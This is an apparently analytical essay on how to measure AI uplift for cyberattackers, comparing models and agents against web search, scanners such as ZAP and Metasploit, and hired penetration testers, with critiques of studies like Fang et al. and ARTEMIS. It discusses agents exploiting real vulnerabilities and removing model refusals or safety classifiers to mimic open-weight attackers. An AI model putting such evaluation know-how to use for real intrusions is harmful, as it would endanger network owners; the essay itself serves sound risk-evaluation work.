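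*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether a language model helps people repair vulnerable code, uses a balanced crossover. Each participant repairs two pieces of code by hand and two with the model, and every piece of code appears in both conditions across the group. This also controls for differences in difficulty between the pieces of code. Participants can use the web in both conditions, so the model is the only resource that changes. The same design would work for short attack tasks.

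### Why a null result does not show zero uplift

A result that is not statistically significant means only that chance could plausibly have produced a difference of that size. It doesn't show that the true difference is zero or even small. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in their table of limitations that success rates varied a lot between participants and that the trial could detect only large effects. Elsewhere they call the uplift for novices and experts negligible, which is a stronger claim than such a trial can support, because the 22% gain for novices could be either noise or a real effect.

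The confidence interval gives a better idea of what a study has ruled out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

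The interval was wide because hardly anyone in either arm finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of that size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Intermediate steps gave Hong and colleagues more data. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped participants get further. Cyber researchers can also measure partial progress by recording each stage of an attack chain, as Meta's trial did with its phases.

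A developer who wants to show that a model adds little over web search needs to decide before the trial what size of uplift would matter. If an increase of 10 percentage points would be worrying, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 10. An interval from −5 to 25 includes zero, so it would count as a null result, but it also includes increases well above 10.

### RAND's randomised trial

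The trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 avoids the fixed-order problem. Aguirre and colleagues assigned half of the 157 participants to work with AI and half to control groups without it, so an hour of practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the model. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI arm had OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in addition to the models mentioned earlier. Participants had eight hours, and those in the AI arm used the models as chatbots.

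Aguirre and colleagues' summary of the trial describes the control groups as having no AI access. It does not specify whether they could use search engines, forums or attack tools, or how the trial handled AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore compares AI access with no AI access, and those rules determine how close this is to a comparison with web search. If control participants could search but saw AI summaries, the trial would understate the uplift over plain search. If they could not search and the AI arm could, the trial would overstate that uplift.

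On the easiest attack chain, the estimated uplift in completion was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. This is weak evidence that AI helps novices more, because most of the completion estimates were not statistically significant.

An increase of 18 points sounds too large to be chance, but with small groups it need not be. Suppose there had been 50 novices in each arm, and 15 finished without AI and 24 with it. (These numbers are invented; only the 18-point difference matches the trial.) The standard error of the difference is

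√(0.48 × 0.52 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.096

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37 points. The same 18 points could then be no effect at all or a doubling of the success rate.

Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. These chains provide little evidence about uplift in completion, because two arms in which nearly everyone fails will have similar completion rates even if participants in one arm got much further.

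The most informative result is that uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift throughout the attack. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. One would also expect this result given a model's main advantage over a search engine, which is that a beginner who doesn't know what a port scan is can't search for one but can describe her problem to a chatbot.

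Participants' motivation may come partly from knowing that they have AI. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that they can rarely hide group assignments from participants, so expectations about AI can affect the results. These expectations confound a study of the model's ability, but in a study of attackers they are arguably part of the effect, because a real attacker also knows that he is using AI and may try something he would otherwise have thought beyond him.

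Onboarding also complicates the analysis of later stages. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each arm, 40 people without AI get past the first question, and 20 of them get past the second. With AI, 70 get past the first and 28 get past the second, eight more than without it. But among those who reached the second question, the success rate is 40% with AI and 50% without it, which makes the model appear harmful, because it helped weaker participants get that far. Analysts can avoid this error by calculating success rates over everyone assigned to each arm, including those who gave up early.

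The speed ratios have a similar weakness because they leave out everyone who failed. By this measure, novices with AI took about 45% as long as novices without it, and technical participants with AI took about 71% as long as those without it. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but both RAND's trial and Meta's suggest larger time savings for the less experienced group.

Results from a competition point the other way. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported Hack The Box's comparison of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so the weaker teams that used them may have differed from the weaker teams that didn't. But novices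 may also get more from a chatbot that explains each step than from an agent whose mistakes they can't recognise. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning novices either a chatbot or an agent.

### Refusals and open weights

The models in RAND's trial were all closed and had safeguards, so the trial does not directly measure what an open-weight model would add. Because of the refusals described earlier, about one in five participants in the AI arm had to follow up at least three times. Aguirre and colleagues concluded that this made participants less efficient.

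Safeguards on a closed model can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that they had designed a cybersecurity experiment with a publicly available model, then found that it had started refusing more often. The developer had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a trial that runs for months, participants who start late may use a different product from those who started early.

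Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem with the developer's help. Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. A cyber trial that used models without these filters, or a helpful-only model (one that does not refuse harmful requests), would more closely match what an attacker could do with downloaded weights.

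It would still not test an open release. Removing the refusals would probably raise the uplift in RAND's trial, but replacing the closed models with less capable open ones would lower it, and the trial doesn't show which effect is larger. Meta's trial did use a model whose weights anyone could download, Llama 3 405B, and Wan and colleagues assessed it without Meta's own safety filters. But that model came out in July 2024 and is now obsolete, and it is weaker than the models in RAND's trial.

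### What changed when an agent did the work

The models in RAND's trial also became outdated quickly. Sperisen and colleagues published their follow-up in June 2026, less than a month after RAND published the trial's results. Claude Code solved every challenge for under $20 in total. Three things had changed since the trial.

| | Randomised trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed frontier models available in August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
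| Form | Chatbot that gives advice | Agent that writes and runs its own commands |
| Human role | Participants carry out the attack | Researchers give simple prompts and deal with stuck processes |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | Randomly assigned controls without AI | None |

Because the model, the form and the human role changed together, the follow-up can't show how much each contributed. The newer models might have helped participants much more even as chatbots. The older ones might have solved some of the challenges if they could have run commands themselves. Removing the participants may also have helped. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

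The follow-up was not a randomised comparison either, because Sperisen and colleagues recruited no new participants and had no new control arm. The natural comparison is with people who had attempted the same challenges months earlier. That comparison is still quite persuasive for the harder challenges. Nearly everyone in both arms of the trial had failed them, so ordinary differences between groups of people are unlikely to explain the agent's success.

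The follow-up, however, measured how well the agent performed when researchers who knew the challenges used it. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, so a novice could presumably have written them. But the novice would first have to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues admit some non-technical users may find daunting, although a chatbot can help. If 60% of novices could get the agent running and it then always succeeded, the uplift over web search would be 60 percentage points minus the success rate novices would have had with search. The follow-up supports the assumption that the agent succeeds, but it doesn't estimate what share of novices could get it running.

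Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. This is useful in a real attack, but in an experiment it makes the second model look faster and cheaper than it is. Anyone repeating the test should therefore restore every machine to its original state between attempts.

The challenges had no active defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues think that such passive targets may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for rehearsing multi-step attacks. Once the tested model succeeds every time, the measured uplift depends only on how often the control arm succeeds, so a stronger model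 can't increase the uplift.

To find out what agents add to web search, researchers could give novices eight hours and a search engine to attempt a break-in, and give a random half of them Claude Code as well. Both groups would start from freshly restored machines and follow the same rules on summaries, forums, walkthroughs and tools. Anyone assigned Claude Code who never got it running would stay in the AI group and count as a failure unless they broke in without it.

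## Comparing with scanners, Metasploit and exploit databases

An attacker can use a search engine to learn about a flaw, but attack tools carry out part of the attack. Comparing a model with these tools measures what it adds for someone who already has the software that hackers relied on before language models. This baseline is easy to get wrong because the tools do different jobs and their results depend heavily on who runs them.

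### What each tool does

ZAP, a free vulnerability scanner for web applications, sends stored test inputs and checks whether the responses match known patterns. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes conventional scanners as working from checklists or rules and performing thousands of tests per run. According to *AWE* (2026), they are very good at finding well-understood flaws but can't create a new test when an application handles its input in an unusual way. They raise false alarms when harmless behaviour resembles a known pattern, and they miss flaws that take several steps to reach. Some scanners specialise, such as sqlmap, which deals only with SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an application's input, but does so very well.

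To use Metasploit, an operator picks a module written for a particular flaw, enters the target's details and runs the module. *AutoPentest* (2025) points out that tools such as Metasploit can already automate the exploitation of an identified flaw. If nobody has written a module for that flaw, though, the operator has to find or write an exploit.

Code from an exploit database doesn't come ready to run, so the attacker has to adapt it. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that analyses public exploit code and packages it for use, built because downloading and running such code was unreliable. The paper reports that the resulting collection covers 1.8 times more remote-code-execution flaws (which let an attacker run commands on a distant machine) than Metasploit does. A control arm that has Metasploit but no exploit database may therefore lack many of the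 exploits that a real attacker could get for free.

### The same tools in different hands

An unattended scanner, a scripted Metasploit run and a competent Metasploit operator are three different baselines.

With an unattended scanner, someone enters an address, starts the scan and saves the report. No one follows up the findings, so the scanner may locate a flaw without anyone breaking in. In a scripted Metasploit run, a program identifies the target's services, matches them to modules and tries each one with preset options. The script can break in, but it fails if the right module needs a setting nobody anticipated. A competent operator reads the scanner's output, discards the implausible findings and corrects the settings. She can also log in to parts of the site the scanner never reached, and switch to code from an exploit database when Metasploit has no module.

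In an invented example, an agent exploits 12 of 20 flaws. The unattended scanner exploits none, the script exploits 3, and the operator exploits 6 with Metasploit alone and 11 with Metasploit and an exploit database. The agent's uplift is then 60 percentage points over the scanner, 45 over the script, 30 over the operator with Metasploit and 5 over the operator with both. Any of these four figures could appear in a paper as the agent's advantage over "existing tools".

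A scripted run is a suitable baseline for studying attackers who hit thousands of machines without giving any of them individual attention. A competent operator is a better baseline for studying a criminal group with trained staff. A novice probably falls somewhere between the two, and the only way to find out where is to test novices with the tools.

### GPT-4 against ZAP and Metasploit

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of a model with these tools. It used 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software that the researchers could reproduce safely on isolated machines. Fourteen came from the CVE database, a public catalogue of known flaws, and one, ACIDRain, from a 2017 academic paper. The set covered websites, Python packages and container management software (containers are isolated environments in which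 programs run). Eight of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical severity.

The agent was written in 91 lines of code. It had a browser, a terminal, web search, a code interpreter and a file editor. In the main experiment, it also had the CVE description of the flaw. The researchers gave each model five tries at each flaw and checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

| Condition | Success within five tries | Average success per try |
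|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 40% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 7% (1 of 15) | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 with the description | 0% | 0% |
| Eight open models with the description | 0% | 0% |
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | Number of tries not reported |

The open models included Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 cost an average of $3.52 per try, or $8.80 per successful exploit including failed tries.

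Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after the cutoff date of GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, or 82%. The headline figures are consistent with one another, but a minor one is not. Fang and colleagues write that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the post-cutoff flaws when it wasn't given the description, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability a third of the time across all 15 flaws and exploited only one of them. It usually settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it, without going back to try other types. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

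These results are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they still illustrate how a tool baseline can go wrong, because "87% against zero" seems to show an enormous uplift over existing tools.

### Why the tools scored zero

Fang and colleagues could not run ZAP or Metasploit on several of the flaws, for instance because they were in Python packages, which neither tool was suited to testing. They still gave both tools a score of 0% on the whole benchmark. The untested flaws should have been left out of the tools' score or reported separately, because a tool that was never run on a flaw hasn't failed to find it.

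Six of the other flaws are of types that scanners were built to find. Five involve cross-site scripting, in which a website is made to run an attacker's code in another user's browser, and one is an SQL injection. A zero on these six is more informative, but how much more depends on the scanner's settings. A scanner can't test a page it never reaches, and some pages appear only after a user logs in or clicks through several menus. GPT-4 took an average of 48.6 steps per run on one WordPress flaw, and 70 of the 100 steps in one successful attack went to navigating the site. Fang and colleagues don't give the tools' versions or settings, or say whether ZAP had a login or how long it ran.

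The crucial fact for Metasploit is whether it had a module for each flaw, and the paper leaves this out too. If it had none for any of the 15, its score of zero reflects the contents of its library in early 2024. An experimenter can check this easily by searching the library for each CVE number on the day of the test. If modules exist for 4 of the 15 flaws, nobody using only those modules can score above 27%, and the report should give that ceiling alongside the result.

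The agent and the tools also had different information. GPT-4 received a description of each flaw, but ZAP can't use one and had to find the flaw from scratch. The closer match for ZAP is GPT-4 without the description, which identified a third of the flaws and exploited 7%. The uplift over ZAP is then about 33 percentage points for finding flaws and 7 for exploiting them, instead of the 87 when GPT-4 had the description.

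A person using Metasploit, however, can read the vulnerability description and look for a matching module. The right comparison for the agent's 87% success rate is that person's success rate, which nobody measured. Fang and colleagues argue that the scanners are "strictly weaker" than their agent because the scanners can't exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. That is fair for unattended software, but an attacker can operate Metasploit herself.

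The set was also small. If we treat the 15 flaws as a random sample of similar ones, a tool that fails on all of them could still succeed on up to 18% of such flaws (the one-sided 95% limit). If the tool could run on only 10 of them, the limit rises to 26%. The same calculation applies to the open models' scores of zero.

### Rohlf's objection

Soon after the study came out, the security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that GPT-4 had probably been applying exploits that other people had already published. He noted that the agent could search the web, and he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The entry for each of these 11 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) linked to the exploit and was often the first result in a Google search.

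Choosing flaws from after the training cutoff means the model can't have memorised the exploit, but an agent with web search can still look it up, so this objection still applies.

Rohlf tried a version of the experiment, giving GPT-4 only the description of one flaw. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits contained. A single manual attempt is weak evidence, especially as the original agent had five tries and could run its own code. But the original experiment should also have given the agent only the description and blocked its access to published exploits.

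The objection also changes how to read the fall from 87% to 7%. Removing the description takes away both the information about what kind of flaw to look for and the search terms the agent would use to find the exploit online. The experiment can't show how much each loss contributed.

GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of the flaws it exploited had no public exploit that he could find. One of those may be ACIDRain, which has no CVE number but is described in a published paper. Copying public exploits therefore can't easily explain all 13 successes, but it could explain most of them. Transcripts of the agent's searches would have shown whether it copied. Fang and colleagues kept their prompts private at OpenAI's request, and Rohlf complained that they had released neither the agent's code nor the model's outputs.

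Rohlf concluded that the study showed GPT-4's value as "an intelligent scanner and crawler", and he warned against confusing things AI can do with things that only AI makes possible. The warning matters more for an uplift study. If GPT-4 finds public code and gets it working for an attacker who couldn't have done so herself, it has made her more dangerous, even though the exploit isn't original. But an attacker who could have got the same code working by herself gains little except time.

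Suppose, though nobody tested it, that a competent operator with access to the NVD could have made all 11 public exploits work and none of the other attacks. She would have scored 73%, and GPT-4's uplift over her would have been about 13 percentage points.

### The 2026 follow-up

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but all four took part in a later study that closes part of the gap. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 14 web vulnerabilities, all from after GPT-4's cutoff. They withheld the descriptions and checked that the agents didn't search for the flaws online. A planning agent explored each site, and a manager passed tasks to specialist agents, each of which had a few documents about its type of attack.

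With GPT-4, the team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries and succeeded in 18% of single tries. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none, as did the same team running on the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

The 42% success rate is good evidence that GPT-4 could exploit some real flaws without reading an exploit written for them. It can't be used to work out how much of the original 87% came from published code, because the follow-up changed the agent, the flaws and the information all at once.

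Four flaws appear in both studies, and one of them, in the ticketing system alf.io, illustrates how much public information can matter. Exploiting it depends on knowing an address that the site never mentions. GPT-4 succeeded in the first study, when it had the flaw's description and web search. According to Rohlf, the published exploit seemed to be little more than a request to that address. In the follow-up, the team of agents had neither the description nor web search and never found the address.

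The tool baseline still has some of the earlier problems. Zhu and colleagues put information needed for each attack, such as a user account, in the agents' prompts, but they do not say whether ZAP received the same accounts. Some of the flaws were in administrators' pages, which a scanner without a login would not normally see. One specialist agent used ZAP itself, and another used sqlmap. The experiment therefore compares unattended tools with a system that has some of the same tools, plus accounts, documents and a model that directs the tools.

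### Controlling for public exploit code

The simplest control against memorised exploits is to use vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends. Novel flaws are a stronger control because there is no public exploit to find. *ZeroDayBench* used 22 novel critical vulnerabilities, although it asked agents to find and patch them, which is a defender's task. However, novel flaws can't represent attacks on one-day vulnerabilities.

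For one-day vulnerabilities, the experimenter should record what was public on the day of each test, because exploit databases grow over time. The record should cover whether exploit code existed, whether it worked on the test machine, how much adaptation it needed and whether Metasploit had a module. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 disclosed vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. During that month, a model that can write the exploit could help someone who might find nothing in an exploit database.

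The record also allows the experimenter to report uplift separately for flaws with and without public code. If q is the share of tested flaws that have public exploit code, the overall uplift is

U = q × U(public code) + (1 − q) × U(no public code)

Suppose an agent exploits 90% of the flaws with public code and 40% of those without, while an operator exploits 85% and 10%. (These figures are invented.) The uplift is 5 percentage points with public code and 30 without it. If 80% of the flaws have public code, the overall uplift is 10 points, and if only 20% do, it is 25. Two studies of the same agent and operator could therefore report different results just because they chose different flaws. In Fang and colleagues' set, at least 73% of the flaws had public code.

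Every arm should also have the same access to exploit databases. Whether to allow them depends on the threat, as with walkthroughs. To test whether a model can write exploits unaided, the experimenter needs to block web search or give the agent a fixed copy of selected pages. Saving the agent's searches lets the experimenter check whether it opened a published exploit.

An unattended scanner gains little from equal access to an exploit database because it can't adapt the code. The comparison only works if the control arm includes a person or another model that can use the code.

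### Later comparisons on the same targets

Two later studies report results for agents and conventional tools on the same flaws. They are the follow-up by Zhu and colleagues and *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 40 critical web vulnerabilities. The table shows both alongside the original study.

| Study | Best agent result within five tries | Conventional tools | Tool configuration | Open-weight models |
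|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | 87% with descriptions | ZAP and Metasploit, 0% | Not given | Eight, all 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, agent teams, 14 flaws | 42% without descriptions | ZAP and Metasploit, 0% | Not given in the experimental setup | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench, 40 flaws | About 13% with descriptions | ZAP, 0% | Version 2.16.1, one run per flaw, all options on | None, since the agents ran on GPT-4o |

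The CVE-Bench paper is inconsistent about the 13% figure. Its introduction gives 13% as the best result with descriptions, while its results section gives 13% without them and 25% with them. A later summary in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, which fits the introduction. *CyberEvolver* used a revised version of the benchmark because an audit had found problems with the validity of the original evaluation.

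*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the ZAP result for CVE-Bench and attributes it to the original benchmark study. This comparison has the clearest tool configuration of all those covered here, but it is unclear whether "all options on" means ZAP could log in, and 24 of the 40 flaws were in applications with a login page. ZAP also had only one run per flaw, while the agents had five tries, though a scanner that repeats the same checks would probably gain little from more runs.

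Sajadi and colleagues rightly treat the ZAP score as context rather than as a controlled baseline. Their system, AXE, exploited 30% of the flaws, but it started with the application's source code, the type of weakness and its location in the code. Agents without this information exploited 10%. A single agent with the same information as AXE exploited 17.5%, so much of AXE's advantage over the uninformed agents came from the information. Comparing AXE's 30% with ZAP's zero would count the benefit of that information as uplift from the model.

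CVE-Bench also shows how much an agent can depend on a conventional tool. One of its systems, T-Agent, had access to sqlmap. Database access accounted for 68% of T-Agent's successful exploits when it worked without vulnerability descriptions, and 30% when it had them. For AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, the share was zero in both settings. In one case, sqlmap found a weakness, but the supervising agent then told its team to continue without the tool. All 12 of their attempts without it failed, and the attack succeeded only when they used sqlmap again. To measure what the model added here, an experimenter would need a control arm in which a person or a simple script ran sqlmap on the same pages.

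### False positives

None of the three comparisons in the table reports the tools' false-positive rates alongside their success rates. Suppose a scanner reports 50 flaws and an agent reports 6, and each has found 5 real ones. The scanner's user has to check 45 false alarms, and the agent's user only one. A study that counts only the real flaws found would put the uplift at zero and miss the time the agent saved.

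Agents produce false alarms too. In a test on a live university network, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found that 82% of the submissions from its own agent, ARTEMIS, were valid, and that AI agents had higher false-positive rates than the professionals. That comparison was with people, so it doesn't show whether agents raise fewer false alarms than scanners.

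Counting only verified exploits keeps false reports out of the experimenter's results, because an automatic check can confirm that someone got in. An attacker has no such check and may waste days on a flaw that isn't there. The experimenter should therefore record every reported flaw, how many were real and how long it took to tell.

The comparison also depends on the test machines. Many exercises put a single vulnerable service on each machine, so there is little that could cause a false alarm. Mai and colleagues built a benchmark of 510 machines, most of which run one to seven harmless services alongside the vulnerable one. An agent has to work out which service is vulnerable before it can attack, and so would an operator with a scanner.

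An agent can also check a scanner's findings. In a separate case study, AXE started from several imprecise warnings by Semgrep, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns, and confirmed that they pointed to a real vulnerability. In the control arm for such a system, a person should check the same warnings without a model.

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) offer a practical way to equalise the starting point. They used a fixed set of conventional tools to collect information about each of 12 vulnerable systems, then gave the same information to all nine models they tested, including the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. An uplift experiment could also give this information to a human operator, so that any difference in results would come from what the operator or the model did next. On average, the models scored only about 0.25 for choosing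 the next attack and for writing the exploit, but most of them date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the frontier.

### What the tool baseline can tell us about open models now

ZAP, Metasploit and the open-weight models tested alongside them all scored zero. The models showed no advantage over the tools on those flaws, but when both score zero, the result is little evidence about uplift, as with the harder chains in RAND's trial. Refusals also held back some of the models, and Zhu and colleagues recorded a refusal rate of 31% for Llama. An attacker could have trained the refusals out, though the open models also tended to repeat the same mistaken approach.

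The models in those tests date from 2023 and 2024. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, so the older models' scores of zero are a poor guide to what an open-weight model released in 2026 can do. An up-to-date comparison would test a current open-weight model against a competent operator with a configured scanner, Metasploit and an exploit database.

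For some tasks, even that operator would be too weak a baseline. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. *ExploitGym* gave agents an input that triggered a known flaw and asked them to turn it into a working attack. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded in 157 and 120 of 898 cases, respectively. A scanner would help little with either task because the flaw is already known, and Metasploit helps only if someone has written a module for that flaw. If there were no suitable module or public exploit code, an attacker without the model would need someone who could write the exploit.

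## Comparing with hired skilled attackers

An attacker who can't write an exploit can sometimes pay someone who can. If the baseline is a hired professional, the experimenter can usually assume the attack is possible. The experiment then measures what the attack costs, how often the attacker can repeat it and who can afford it.

A model can therefore do worse than a professional and still add risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a professional breaks into 80% of targets and charges $5,000 per attempt, while an agent breaks into 20% and costs $50 per attempt. The uplift in success rate is −60 percentage points. But for $5,000, an attacker could hire the professional for one attempt or run the agent 100 times, breaking into about 20 targets if they can find 100 of similar difficulty. Someone with only $50 could run the agent once but couldn't hire the professional.

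Cheap attempts matter less to an attacker with only one target. A state team that has to get into a particular ministry gains little from break-ins elsewhere, so the success rate against that ministry is still the better measure.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems. In this one, ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. The researchers didn't add or remove any machines for the study.

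Each professional received a flat $2,000, was asked to work for at least ten hours, and had four days of access to the network. Each had a student-level account and a virtual machine with the usual hacking tools. The instructions told them to work as they normally would and did not mention AI assistance.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, is a scaffold, which is a program that organises the work of language models. A supervising model keeps a task list and gives jobs to sub-agents, which can attack several machines at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Both ARTEMIS configurations ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted towards the results.

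One configuration used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, o3, o3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as supervisors, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents. All are closed models. The researchers released the code for ARTEMIS, which someone could adapt to run an open-weight model, but they did not test one.

| Entrant | Submissions | Valid findings | Rank out of 15 | Model cost per hour |
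|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked professional | 13 | 13 | 1 | – |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11 | Not reported |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | – |

The professionals each made between 3 and 13 valid findings and together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. The ranking combined the technical complexity of each finding with its severity, although a real attacker has no reason to prefer a complex break-in to a simple one. Including complexity made little difference to the mixed-model configuration, which came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

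ARTEMIS's higher false-positive rate came mostly from the GPT-5 configuration, which had four invalid submissions and one duplicate. The mixed-model configuration had two invalid submissions, while the ten professionals together had one invalid submission and one duplicate out of 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had replied "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page.

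Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported minor configuration faults on the same system instead. But ARTEMIS got into an old server from the command line after the professionals had given up on it because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers would not load its page.

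The researchers also gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With enough help, it found each one at least once. The agent apparently struggled mainly with knowing where to look, so a hired expert who chose the targets might complement it.

The study counted only one run of each configuration, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests. The professionals also had less than the one or two weeks that most penetration tests take. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent could stay hidden as well as a professional.

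The highest-ranked professional had studied the network extensively before receiving the virtual machine, which may have inflated the human results. An appendix describes how the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with another participant's. It is unclear whether the scored runs used this version. If they did, someone in the human arm had helped to improve the agent.

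### What the hourly prices leave out

The study's abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second and that certain variants cost $18 an hour, but the configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 configuration came seventh.

The researchers compared both prices with the average pay of a US penetration tester, which the job site Indeed puts at $125,034 a year. That is about $60 an hour over 52 weeks of 40 hours. At that rate, the configuration that beat nine professionals saved almost nothing, and the other saved 70% but beat only five.

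Unlike an employee's pay, a contractor's fee also has to cover equipment, insurance, unpaid time between jobs and profit. The $2,000 in the study works out at up to $200 an hour, which would make even the $59 configuration look cheap. But the $2,000 was a payment to research participants, and some may have accepted less than their usual rate because the work interested them. An experimenter who wants a realistic contractor's price could ask several firms for quotes on the same job.

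The agent's hourly price leaves out supervision. If a person paid w dollars an hour watches the agent for a share h of the time, the hourly cost is

model cost + w × h

If the supervisor is paid $60 an hour, the $18 configuration stays cheaper than a penetration tester until supervision takes about 42 minutes of every hour, and the $59 configuration until it takes about one minute. In the study, a team member watched the agents the whole time and a member of the IT department monitored the network. The hourly prices don't include their time.

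An attacker would need to supervise his agent less than this, since he may not care if it crashes a hospital's server. He would still have to check false reports, and a noisy action by the agent could give him away.

Findings also differ in value. The GPT-5 configuration's six valid findings included a badly configured cookie, but also two servers that accepted the manufacturer's default administrator password. An attacker who wants to steal files may need only one of those servers. Every professional also found at least one vulnerability that gave system or administrator access. For an attacker who wants files, the cost of reaching them is a better measure than the cost per finding.

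### Human teams with and without AI

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives detailed figures for NeuroGrid, the November 2025 competition mentioned earlier, in which some teams used AI agents and others didn't. People directed and checked the agents, so the AI teams were more like a hired contractor who uses AI than a model that replaces the contractor.

Of the 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge, 87 solved at least one (72.5%, though the report gives 73.3%), compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%). The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI-assisted team.

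The report gives two different figures for the overall advantage. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without it, a ratio of 1.7. These averages leave out the teams that solved nothing, which were more common among human-only teams. Counting them as zero gives roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of nearly 3.

Hack The Box got the other figure, 3.2, by dividing the AI-assisted solve rate by the human-only rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This method can make an advantage look larger than it is. Suppose half the teams on each side solve one challenge, while 5% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human-only teams solve another. The ratios are 1 and 5, which average 3, even though the average solve rates are 27.5% for AI-assisted teams and 25.5% for human-only teams.

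The ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. This may be weak evidence that AI helps experts less, because the comparison included only six AI-assisted teams if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately. These teams were also about four times as fast as their human-only counterparts, although the speed figures include only teams that solved a given challenge.

IT Brief New Zealand wrote that less skilled teams in the same contest did worse with AI. The solve rates don't support this, because the advantage of teams using AI was largest when Hack The Box included every team. Hack The Box's report instead warns that beginners can solve more challenges with AI without learning to check its output.

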